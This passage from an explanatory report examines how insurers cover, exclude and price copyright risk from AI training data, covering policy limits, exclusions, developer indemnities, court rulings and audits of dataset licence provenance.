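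There is better evidence that cover is scarce. Kevin Kalinich, the head of cyber risk at Aon, which OpenAI had engaged, said that insurers lack enough capacity for companies that build models. Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* quotes him as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Copyright poses this kind of risk because many developers copied the same collections and rely on the same defence. EconoFact adds that insurers have too little data on AI losses to predict them.

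### Why a policy might not pay

An insured developer can still receive nothing for a training-data claim, for instance if its wrongdoing was deliberate. In California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, section 533 of the Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for a loss caused by the policyholder's wilful act. According to Judge Alsup's order, an Anthropic cofounder downloaded Books3 knowing that it consisted of unauthorised copies, so an insurer could argue that the rule applied.

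That argument may fail, because "wilful" has a wider meaning in copyright law. Reckless disregard for the owner's rights can be enough to raise the maximum award to $150,000, while the California rule generally requires something closer to an intention to do harm. Many professional liability policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court makes a final finding, and Anthropic settled before any such finding. This gives developers with such policies an extra reason to settle, and their insurers may have to help pay for conduct that would not have been covered after such a finding. An insurer could still try to prove wilfulness in a separate dispute over the policy.

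Insurers also exclude claims that the policyholder knew about, or should have expected, before the policy began. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023. If OpenAI bought its AI cover after that, the policy probably excludes the lawsuit, and the insurer might treat later claims over the same training as part of that lawsuit. The policy would then mainly cover newer kinds of claim, however high its limit.

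Good provenance records make this problem worse. A developer whose records list LibGen can hardly call a lawsuit over it unexpected. If the developer discloses the entry, the underwriter will probably exclude that collection, and if it hides the entry, the insurer may later cancel the policy. Records can still help a developer insure its other data, since the underwriter can exclude one source instead of the whole corpus.

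A retroactive date excludes acts before that date from coverage, as in the earlier example of a policy that covered Anthropic's 2022 download but not those of 2021. The rule is harder to apply to training because developers reuse old collections. A model trained in 2026 might use copies downloaded in 2020, and software makes fresh copies for each training run. The developer could argue that the new copies are new acts, and the insurer could argue that everything follows from the original download. A dated record would at least establish which copies were made and when.

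The last obstacle is the coverage limit. The table applies OpenAI's reported maximum coverage of $300 million to claims against Anthropic, only for scale. Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic over the use of 21,231 works, and AllMind puts the highest possible award at $3.18 billion.

| Claim | Amount | Share that $300 million would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Music publishers, at about $3,000 a work | $64 million | All, apart from the retention |
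| Music publishers, ordinary maximum | $637 million | 47% |
| Authors' settlement | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| Music publishers, wilful maximum | $3.18 billion | 9% |
| Authors, theoretical maximum | $1.05 trillion | 0.03% |

Policy limits fall far below the amounts claimed in complaints, but not always below the amounts paid in settlements. A $300 million policy would help with the music publishers' claims if they accepted the authors' rate, though nobody has suggested that they would. One limit usually has to cover all the claims made in a year, and in many policies legal costs also count against it. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic in August 2026, adding another claim.

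### Paying with investors' money

A company that cannot buy enough cover can insure itself by setting money aside for losses. Dey reports that OpenAI considered doing this with money from investors and discussed creating its own insurer, known as a captive. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a press report on the same discussions, reports that OpenAI said it had some insurance, was considering other structures and did not have a captive.

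A captive collects premiums from its parent and holds them as reserves for future claims. It may also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for an insurer, to cover losses above a certain amount. Keeping the money in a separate company with its own accounts imposes some discipline, but the parent still bears the risk. If a captive with $200 million in reserves faced a $1.5 billion settlement and had no reinsurance, the parent would have to pay the other $1.3 billion.

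The advantage of self-insurance over a commercial policy is that the developer pays for its own losses and so keeps its full incentive to prevent them, as in the first column of the earlier example. But self-insurance also removes the outsider who would ask to see the records. A reinsurer might ask, but a developer that just sets aside cash answers only to its investors.

Anthropic's ability to pay its settlement has grown quickly. By late 2025 it had raised more than $30 billion, and its lawyers had warned that statutory damages could threaten the business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. The whole settlement is just over 1% of what it held. EconoFact's account, in which unprofitable companies turn to investors and insurers because they have no other money, fits late 2025 better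 than October 2026.

This weakens an insurer's main threat against the largest developers. A film producer who loses cover may lose the distribution deal. For a company with $131 billion in cash, a $300 million policy is protection worth about 0.2% of that cash, and the company could reasonably decide that keeping the policy isn't worth opening its data records to underwriters. But a claim a tenth the size of the Anthropic settlement could bankrupt a small developer.

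### Is the developer its customers' insurer?

Developers have also taken on some of their customers' risk. A business that publishes text or images made by an AI model might infringe someone's copyright without knowing it, so the largest developers offer indemnities, which are promises to defend the customer and pay any damages. The table summarizes these promises as the companies introduced them in 2023 and early 2024. Each company can revise its terms.

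| Company | Who gets the promise | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Paying business users of Copilot products, and later of its Azure OpenAI service | Keep the required filters on; do not try to produce infringing material |
| Adobe | Businesses on eligible plans for its Firefly image generator | Use the eligible features |
| Google | Users of listed business products, for claims over both training data and output | For output, do not deliberately infringe |
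| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise users and developers who build on its models | Do not ignore filters or use output known to infringe; have rights to any material supplied |
| Anthropic | Commercial customers | Stay within the terms of service; no cover for infringement caused by the customer's own material or changes |

These indemnities work much like liability insurance. The developer takes on another company's risk, includes the charge in the product's price, and refuses to pay if the customer breaks the conditions. The conditions control moral hazard, since a protected customer might otherwise switch off filters or ask for a near copy of a famous character. However, a developer doesn't assess each customer or charge riskier ones more, and insurance regulators don't require it to hold reserves against the indemnities. In those respects an indemnity is closer to a product warranty.

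A warranty of this kind puts the cost on the company that chose the training data and is best able to prevent the problem. Adobe could make its promise with some confidence because it said it had trained Firefly on licensed stock images, openly licensed material and works out of copyright. But if a court found that a model's ordinary output infringed, the developer would owe money for its own liability and to many customers in the same months. An insurer spreads its risk across unrelated clients, but the developer's customers all use the same few models. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit, and those could cost more than its own lawsuits.

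Copyright owners have mostly sued developers so far, so developers' promises to indemnify their customers have rarely been tested. Those promises may still have reduced the demand for provenance records. Film distributors want an insurance policy as well as the producer's promise, because a small production company may be unable to pay a claim. Customers of Microsoft or Google have less reason to worry about that. Aragon Research's *Anthropic's $1.5B Fee Fails to Fix AI's IP Problem* advises businesses to demand an indemnity and to ask developers how they obtained their data. A customer with an indemnity has less need to ask, unless the developer is too small for its promise to be worth much.

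### Where the law stands

Anthropic's payment settled one company's dispute but set no precedent for other courts (The Next Web, *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*). In its October 2026 prospectus, the company said that how copyright law applies to model training "has not been authoritatively resolved" (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

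| Case | Court | Position on training |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | US district court, June 2025 | Fair use, but not the pirated library; settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta | US district court, June 2025 | Fair use, because the authors had little evidence of harm to their market |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | US district court, February 2025 | Not fair use; a legal search tool, not a generative model; appealed |
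| New York Times v. OpenAI | US district court, filed 2023 | No ruling on fair use when the US government intervened in September 2026 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | English High Court, November 2025 | Getty dropped its claim over training; the model was not an infringing copy |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Song lyrics memorised in a model were unlawful copies |
| Kneschke v. LAION | Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | A legal exception allowed the copying of images to build a dataset |

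Anthropic and Meta both won on training, but the judges disagreed about why. Judge Vince Chhabria, in Meta's case, thought that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. The authors suing Meta lost because they had not proved this harm. The Thomson Reuters case was still on appeal in June 2026 and may produce the first opinion from a US appeals court, according to Aesop Academy (2026).

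The US government has since sided with OpenAI, arguing in a September 2026 brief in the New York Times case that training is generally fair use (Brittain, 2026, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*). The brief does not bind the judge. Dozens of other cases are pending, and EconoFact mentions a class action that copyright owners filed against Meta in May 2026.

The European cases would worry an insurer asked to give worldwide cover. Getty dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, and the judge found that Stability's model did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. A week later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, the Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. The cases involved different models, but the rulings suggest that courts in London and Munich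 could give a developer opposite answers to the same legal question.

The Hamburg case depended on a European exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Owners can opt out of the exception unless the mining is for scientific research. A useful provenance record for Europe would therefore also include whether the owner had opted out when the developer copied the work, which is hard to establish years later.

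### How a final ruling would change demand for cover

Suppose a developer trained on one million books whose owners had registered the copyrights in time, and 5,000 of those books came from pirate libraries. If the US Supreme Court ruled that training is fair use but left piracy unprotected, the developer would owe money only for the 5,000. At Anthropic's rate that is $15 million, which ordinary policies could cover. Developers would need less insurance, but insurers would be more willing to sell it, as they were to documentary makers once fair use claims became predictable. Underwriters would mainly need to know where each copy came from, and a developer without records could not show that only 5,000 of the million were pirated.

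If the court ruled that training is not fair use, the same developer would face at least $750 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, unless it could prove innocent infringement. No sensible insurer would then cover models already trained, because the loss would no longer be uncertain. Insurers could still cover new models trained on licensed works, but they would need proof of each licence, much like the chain of title for a film.

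Courts could also decide each case on its own facts, as Judge Chhabria's reasoning would require. The result would depend on whether a particular model had harmed the market for particular works, which may only become clear after people have used the model for some time. Even with a complete provenance record, an underwriter then could not tell before training whether the copying would be lawful, so insurers would have good reason to keep limits low or exclude the claims.

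## What do insurers now exclude, cover and ask about AI?

Some insurers have responded to this uncertainty by excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses that remove generative AI claims from general liability cover. Others have started to sell affirmative cover, which explicitly insures AI. Both changes mainly affect businesses that use AI. There is no good evidence that any insurer requires developers to provide a record of their training data, and three recent application forms don't ask for one.

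### What the Verisk forms remove

Verisk, which owns the form-drafting body ISO, wrote general liability exclusions for generative AI because insurers asked for a way to exclude the new risk, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big I, a trade association for insurance agents. Insurers can choose whether to use the three forms that have attracted the most interest.

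| Form | Policy it modifies | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products sold and jobs completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel and copyright infringement in the policyholder's own advertisements. The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. The link between the AI and the claim can be slight. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the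 insurer could refuse to pay.

These forms change little for claims over training data. The standard general liability policy already limited copyright cover to advertisements, so it would rarely have covered a developer sued by authors over a pirated library. A shop that makes its own advertisements with an image generator loses more, because the policy might have paid if a picture copied someone's photograph. Developers mainly lose cover for claims of physical harm, such as a lawsuit by parents who blame a chatbot for their child's suicide.

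### How widely insurers use them

The most cited figure comes from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors. It searched state regulators' files up to July 31, 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Almost all of the 4,078 (3,955) concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, including general liability and errors-and-omissions insurance.

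Each record is a filing with a state, not a policy. One insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 records, and it may then attach the form to all of its policies or to none. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same count, which doesn't show how many commercial general liability (CGL) policies carry the exclusion. The article does establish that large insurers are involved, since Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own versions by April.

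Regulators had approved more than 80% of the forms insurers had submitted, according to Trout and colleagues. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, expected insurers to start using the forms soon but said nobody would know how widely until policies came up for renewal. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells replacement cover.

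*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers still had no AI wording in September. An errors-and-omissions policy may therefore still cover a developer's AI without mentioning it, though the developer would probably have to argue for that cover after a lawsuit.

### Exclusions that reach developers

Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes coverage for claims over anyone's "use, deployment, or development" of AI. The word "development" matters because copying books to build a training set is an ordinary part of developing a model.

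A developer with this exclusion could try to argue that its library was separate from its AI work. Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library as a separate use from training. But the argument would be awkward for a developer also defending a copyright lawsuit, where its best defence would be that it copied the books to train a model.

Insurers' definitions of AI also vary. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* describes one insurer that defines AI as any machine-based system that turns input data into predictions, content or decisions, which could include a spam filter. Other insurers exclude only generative AI and name products such as ChatGPT and Midjourney.

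*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI exclusions were spreading through errors-and-omissions policies as well as general liability policies. The errors-and-omissions exclusions matter more to companies that train models, because those policies were the most likely to provide silent cover for a training-data claim.

### Cover that names AI

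Trout and colleagues divide the new products into additions to existing policies, often with a low cap on AI losses, and separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. The separate policies cover problems such as false model outputs, leaked data and intellectual property infringement. The researchers describe the products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow.

The highest limit on the market is $50 million, and individual sellers may offer less. A $50 million limit equals about 3% of Anthropic's settlement with authors. At that settlement's average payment of about $3,100 a work, it would cover roughly 16,000 books, before legal costs.

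The clearest cover for training data is one that the insurer AXA XL introduced in 2024 as an addition to a cyber policy. It covers negligently failing to get permission to use particular items or data, data poisoning (when an attacker corrupts the training data) and some regulatory violations. AXA XL designed it for businesses building their own generative models and sells it in North America, Europe and Asia.

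Because of the word "negligently", this cover suits a developer that relied on a wrong licence label, but not one that knowingly downloaded a pirate library. The difficult case is a company that didn't ask for permission because its lawyers thought training was fair use. If a court later rejected that defence, the insurer could argue that the company's decision was deliberate rather than negligent.

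Testudo works with insurers at Lloyd's of London and planned to launch at the end of 2025. Before the launch, Big I described Testudo's policies as covering copyright claims only if an AI system's output caused them. The policies were for companies that use other firms' AI. Testudo said it would not yet insure developers, or companies that customise existing models, because technology errors-and-omissions policies already covered them. That reason will no longer hold if exclusions keep spreading through those policies. Testudo may have changed its terms since Big I described them.

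The table sets out what is known about the main sellers.

| Seller | Product | Training-data copyright claims | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA XL | Addition to a cyber policy, for businesses building a generative model | Covered if the failure to get permission was negligent | Not known |
| CFC | AI wording in several existing policies | Unclear | Not known |
| Testudo (2025 plans) | Separate policy for businesses using other firms' AI | Not covered; developers could not buy it | No "invasive" audits |
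| Armilla and Munich Re | Generative AI cover | Not known | Not known |
| Relm | Errors-and-omissions cover for AI products | Depends on the policy wording | Not known |
| Embroker | Addition to technology errors-and-omissions and cyber policies | Not known | Not known |

CFC (2026), a specialist insurer, announced in June that it would add explicit AI wording to seven of its policies so that customers would not have to rely on silent cover. In July CFC extended this to its media policy, which covers intellectual property infringement. Its intellectual property policy followed in September, according to *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026). Saying that a policy applies when AI is involved does not settle whether it covers the copying done to train a model, which may have happened years before the policy began.

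Embroker includes its AI cover in every quote for technology errors-and-omissions or cyber insurance. If every applicant is offered the cover, a company doesn't have to prove anything about its data to qualify.

### One claim or ten thousand?

The wording of these policies could matter as much as their limits. Many policies apply a retention to each claim and have a clause that combines related claims into one. Trout and colleagues want insurers to say in advance how these clauses would apply to AI, for example whether several losses caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

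Suppose a developer copied 10,000 books from one pirate library and owed $3,000 for each, or $30 million in total. Its policy has a $50 million limit and a retention of $1 million per claim. If the download counts as one claim, the insurer pays $29 million. If each book is a separate claim, every claim falls below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. A single class action would support treating the download as one claim, but separate suits by authors might not. A dated provenance record could help the developer by showing that all the books came from the same download.

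### What application forms ask

Three recent application forms contain very little about training data. Underwriters can ask follow-up questions in private, though, so a written application shows only the minimum an insurer wants to know.

| Form | Questions closest to training data | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| At-Bay, technology errors-and-omissions (June 2026) | Does the applicant have a formal process to avoid infringing others' intellectual property? | Yes or no |
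| Philadelphia Indemnity | What share of revenue comes from AI software or services? Does the business use generative AI to produce original content? | A percentage; yes or no |
| Unnamed insurer, "AI Software" | Does the applicant use web scraping, automated data collection or third-party online data? | Yes or no |

At-Bay's *Tech E&O Insurance Short Application* (2026) lists 17 remote-access products and asks applicants to tick the ones they use, but on copyright it asks only whether a process exists. At-Bay also sells cyber insurance, and cyber insurers have learned from claims that it matters which products a company uses, as Coalition did with one Cisco device. A developer whose lawyers had approved its fair use argument could probably answer "yes" to the copyright question without having listed any sources of its training data.

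Another question on the same At-Bay form could do more, because it asks whether the applicant knows of any fact or circumstance that could reasonably lead to a claim, which would include a pirated library in its training data. At-Bay reserves the right to rescind a policy over a misrepresentation or omission. But as with exclusions for known claims, a company that had never checked its data would be safer than one with careful records.

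Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes the Philadelphia questions and notes that the application has no useful definition of AI. It advises businesses to agree on a definition with the insurer and to tie each answer to a specific date. This is sensible advice for avoiding disputes, but a dated answer about training data would be less useful to an insurer, because the developer could change its sources a month later.

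Of the three, the question closest to provenance is in the *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application*, an online form that does not identify the insurer. It is a yes-or-no question about whether the applicant relies on outside models, open-source software or external datasets. A "yes" could mean that the company trained a model on a million scraped books or that it uses a free programming tool. The visible questions don't cover licences, dates or lists of sources, though gaps in the numbering suggest that some answers may bring up more questions.

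Three forms are a small sample, and none comes from Munich Re, Armilla, Testudo or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Those specialists have more reason than a general insurer to investigate how a company built its model, so some insurers may ask for provenance records. The forms suggest only that insurers don't routinely ask for these records when selling technology insurance, whereas they do routinely ask for a copyright report when insuring a film.

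Some advisers want insurers to ask more. Mondaq's *Questions insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* suggests asking whether a client builds its own AI and how it uses data to train its models. These questions would at least prompt discussion of data sources, but they are recommendations and don't show what underwriters do.

### What an underwriter should inspect, according to the July 2026 paper

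*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, includes the only checklist among these sources that mentions provenance by name. The paper is about insuring AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. It advises underwriters to ask how much freedom an agent has, who manages its risks and what happened in past incidents, and to check technical safeguards, including the "integrity of training data provenance and pipeline".

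The paper does not explain this item or specify which documents would satisfy it. It appears near access controls and other cybersecurity measures on the list, so "integrity" may mean mainly that nobody has tampered with the data. A security log would show an underwriter whether a file had changed since the developer downloaded it, but not whether the developer had any right to download it, which matters for copyright risk. A record of the kind described at the start could show both.

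Elsewhere the paper says that a good standard for AI should start with the collection of training data and consider copyright holders. But it focuses mostly on companies that build products on other firms' models, and it mentions the multibillion-dollar lawsuits over training only in a footnote. It also advises insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, because three providers account for more than 80% of the business market and one fault could affect thousands of policyholders. If insurers treated infringing output as such a failure, the developer's customers would not be covered for the claims to which its provenance records are most relevant.

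The paper argues that certification against a good standard could do much of an underwriter's work. One candidate is AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025 and revises every quarter. To be certified, an agent has to pass an outside evaluator's tests. The standard also prescribes specific safeguards for some problems. For false statements, for example, it requires citations that users can see and filters that compare an answer with its sources. But AIUC-1 has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models, so a business could certify an agent without anyone examining the data used to train its model.

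Several of the paper's 37 authors could gain from its recommendations. It discloses that three work for AIUC, though the author list shows four. Others work for insurers and brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon, and one works for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. To limit this conflict of interest, the paper compares AIUC-1 with three rival standards on the same criteria and describes AIUC-1's disadvantages. Its admission that AIUC-1 leaves out model developers is more credible because it comes from the standard's owner.

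### Why insurers find the risk hard to price

Insurers usually estimate future losses from past ones, and AI has a short history. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that so far include very few businesses that only use AI. Insurers therefore have the least data on the main customers for their new policies. For developers, the only large payout insurers can use as a guide is Anthropic's settlement. It concerned pirated books, so it is of little help in estimating the cost of a claim over lawfully bought books or scraped web pages.

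Even with more data, insurers would still face the problem of many losses arriving at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a faulty AI inspection system that passes a whole production run, turning one mistake into thousands of identical claims. A single court ruling can also cause many copyright losses. Brittain (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, reports that in September a US appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over a former legal-research rival. That case concerned a search tool, but a similar appeal ruling against a generative model could make fair use a less reliable defence for every developer at once.

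To see why this raises the price of insurance, suppose an insurer sells $50 million of cover to each of ten developers, and each developer has a 10% chance of a loss that uses up its whole limit.

| | Losses are unrelated | One ruling decides all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance that claims exceed $200 million | About 0.2% | 10% |
| Money needed to be reasonably safe | $200 million | $500 million |

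The average loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs an extra $300 million available if one ruling decides everything. If its investors want a 10% annual return on that money, premiums have to rise by $30 million, more than half the average claims.

Provenance records could help an insurer avoid covering ten developers who all depend on fair use, though they cannot stop a court from rejecting that defense. An underwriter who knew that five of the ten had trained only on licensed archives could expect those five to survive a ruling against fair use. Without records, the underwriter has to assume that all ten could lose together.

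Records would also help insurers because developers know more about their data than insurers do. Suppose one developer, with fully licensed data, has a 2% chance of losing $50 million, and another, with pirated books in its corpus, has an 18% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge each $5 million to cover its average claims. The licensed developer expects to lose only $1 million and may decline, leaving the insurer with the riskier client and a premium that is $4 million too low. Trout and colleagues think the danger of this problem, called adverse selection, is high for AI agents. If the licensed developer could show reliable records, the insurer could offer it cover for about $1 million.

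Businesses seem to want AI insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which more than 90% of business leaders saw a need for cover designed for generative AI. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. On a $20,000 premium, 10% is $2,000, which might pay for an underwriter to read a questionnaire but not to investigate a training corpus.

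### Do exclusions make developers keep records?

The argument that exclusions encourage record-keeping is that a developer without insurance has to pay for its own losses, so it should take more care to avoid them. This holds in the invented example of a developer facing a possible $1.5 billion loss. With $300 million of cover at a flat premium, the company had no reason to spend $80 million on records. If its insurer excluded AI claims, records would save it $90 million on average, so it would keep them.

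An exclusion changes a developer's decision about keeping records only if the developer had a lot of insurance to lose. With $50 million of silent cover, records would already have saved the company $87 million, so the exclusion would not change its decision. Few insurers are likely to have provided much more than that by accident, and the largest developers already bear most of their training-data losses themselves. An exclusion also would not change the decision of the small company with $50 million in assets, because records would still save it only $3 million.

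An exclusion also applies regardless of a developer's records, so it encourages documentation only if the developer can buy the cover back by showing them. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand" of this kind. But Trout and colleagues describe exclusions as a market exit with no clear way back, and Rosanes found that no admitted insurer (one licensed by the state) was selling a replacement for the lost cover. By contrast, cyber insurance was already on sale when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability.

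Lawyers' letters on fair use became routine in film after insurers agreed to accept them in exchange for cover, which shows the difference a buy-back can make. At present limits, though, a buy-back would give AI developers only a weak financial incentive to keep records. If records cut the chance of a loss from 10% to 4%, the fair premium for $50 million of cover, the highest limit now available, falls from $5 million to $2 million. That $3 million discount would bring the small company's total saving to $6 million, but its records cost $15 million. The limit would have to reach $200 million before the discount made up the difference.

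Exclusions may even reduce the number of questions insurers ask, because an underwriter who has removed AI claims from a policy has no financial reason to find out how the applicant trained its model.

Pressure from customers could matter more to a developer than a premium discount. Relm Insurance's *Tech E&O for AI Products* tells companies selling AI to large businesses that purchasing departments will ask for proof that they can defend claims and pay damages. Relm sells this insurance, so it has an interest in saying so. If it is right, a small uninsured developer could lose a contract, much as an uninsured filmmaker can lose a distributor. But the customer would be checking that the developer could pay for a mistake, and an insurer could certify that without asking where the training data came from.

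## Can an underwriter check what a model was trained on?

An insurer that asked for a record of training data would have to check whether the developer lawfully obtained each item on the list and whether the list is complete. Checking the entries is slow but familiar work, similar to a film insurer's review of licences. Checking completeness is much harder, because a missing entry leaves nothing to inspect. An underwriter could now catch many wrong entries at a reasonable cost, but could not yet prove that a large developer had left nothing out.

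### Formats for describing a dataset

The best-known format is the datasheet, in which a dataset's creators answer a set of questions in prose about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and how others may use it. A datasheet works well for one dataset but badly for hundreds, because somebody has to read each one. *The Data Provenance Initiative* therefore presents software that produces a "Data Provenance Card", a structured file listing the sources, creators and licences of every dataset in a collection. An underwriter could search this file for licences that forbid commercial use.

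Software companies already keep similar files, called bills of materials, which list every component of a program and its licence. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026) describe two standards for them, SPDX and CycloneDX, that now also cover AI models. The eight points in the Data & Trust Alliance's standards would fit into such a file.

All these formats can hold false information. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers also sign their statements. The developer lists the datasets, their versions and how it sampled from them, then ties the signed list to a digital fingerprint of the exact model file. The signature would give an insurer a fixed record of what the developer had represented about a particular model, so the developer could not swap in a better list after a lawsuit, though the original list could still be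 false.

### What auditors found when they checked the labels

The Data Provenance Initiative checked the licence labels on Hugging Face and two other websites against the creators' own licences for 1,858 datasets that developers use to adapt language models to particular tasks.

| Website | Licence missing | Label too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
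| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The researchers reduced the share of datasets with missing licences to about 30% by going back to the original papers and project pages. They think many wrong labels came from contributors who mistook a project's code licence for its data licence. An underwriter's staff could do the same work, but it took legal experts and volunteers a lot of time, and they still couldn't find a licence for every dataset.

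Experts disagree about what a missing licence means. The Initiative's researchers argue that a creator who attached no licence imposed no conditions, so a developer can often treat the data as usable, depending on how much risk it will accept. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Label* that the owner keeps every right by default. An insurer should take the second view, because a court would ask who gave permission, and a missing licence is weak evidence that anyone did.

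A dataset with a correct licence label may still lack the paperwork behind it. The MIT and Apache licences let anyone reuse a work, provided they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing* audited 1,015 datasets with such labels and found that 96.5% did not include the licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice. This is probably less serious for an insurer than it sounds, because a creator who chose "MIT" from a menu meant to allow reuse and is unlikely to sue over a missing file. The serious risk is that someone who never owned the work chose the label.

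Books3 is the clearest case, because the pirated collection circulated under an MIT label. A developer asked about licences could have answered "yes" and shown the label. *Don't Trust the Label* calls this licence laundering. The paper traced 232,270 routes from a dataset through a model to a finished application, and 62.3% passed through at least one item with no declared licence.

These routes overlap heavily, which could help insurers. One-tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was trained on a dataset without one. The study included 3,120 datasets, so that tenth is at most 312. A few lawyers could research them once and share the results with every underwriter, which would be a cheap version of the shared register that insurers have had little reason to pay for. But the study could only trace models whose publishers listed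 their training data, and publishers do this for only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face.

A developer that knows its sources can license its model accordingly. Nvidia released its search model NV-Embed-v2 for non-commercial use only because, a company representative said, it had trained the model on non-commercial datasets. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) identifies the likely source as MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection intended for non-commercial research. Commercial customers have to use separately licensed Nvidia products instead.

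### Web pages, bought data and synthetic text

Some kinds of data make it hard to trace rights to an owner, however careful the developer is. Web scrapes are the largest such category. A crawler copies pages without any contract, and the licence on a finished web dataset can mislead. FineWeb and Dolma, two widely used collections, carry an open licence that covers the collection as a whole but not the documents in it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1* that page authors still control their copyright.

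Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of the web for pages with a Creative Commons marker, which signals that the owner permits reuse. Many matches were false, such as pages where the license covered a photograph but not the article. So they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those that freely licensed all their content, which left about 260 million documents. An underwriter could check those 1,000 decisions much more easily than 260 million pages.

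A developer that buys data has a contract and the seller's promise that it owns the data. As with Flagstar's home loans, that promise may be false, and the seller may be unable to pay when the buyer finds out. Kandpal and colleagues faced a similar problem with YouTube, where people sometimes upload other people's work under an open licence. They rejected an existing collection of openly licensed videos and chose more than 2,000 channels that publish original material. An insurer could apply the same rule to purchased data by asking whether the seller made the work or can show a written transfer from whoever did.

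Synthetic data is text that one model generates and a developer uses to train another. An accurate entry might be "written by model X", but an underwriter would still need to know what model X was trained on, and its developer probably keeps that secret. Contracts may also restrict the use of synthetic data. OpenAI's terms, which applied to 12.3% of the licences in the Initiative's collection, forbid customers to build competing models with its output, but they may not bind a developer that got the dataset from somebody else. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text because nobody has settled whether people can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

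### What a documented corpus costs in performance

This checking produced the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. All of it is meant to be openly licensed or out of copyright, so the collection comes close to the record an underwriter would want. The models that Kandpal and colleagues trained on it show what a developer gives up by using only such text.

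The first experiment compared small models trained in the same way on different datasets. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, an unlicensed web collection, beat the Common Pile model on most tests, but not on two tests of academic knowledge. The Common Pile model was noticeably weaker at everyday common sense, possibly because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

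The researchers then trained two larger models, called Comma, on one trillion and two trillion tokens. The first beat older models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. But there was not enough good text to train on much more, and training the second model repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, outperformed both.

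At the scale of one trillion tokens, a developer gives up little by using a documented open corpus. Nobody has shown that a developer could build one of today's leading models this way, and the limited supply of open text suggests that it would have to buy licences for much more. An insurer that covered only fully licensed training would mostly attract small developers with narrow products.

### How much a clean sample proves

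Kandpal and colleagues warn that some unlicensed material may remain in the Common Pile despite their efforts. An auditor could estimate how much by checking a random sample, as Assured Guaranty's expert did with 800 of Flagstar's loans.

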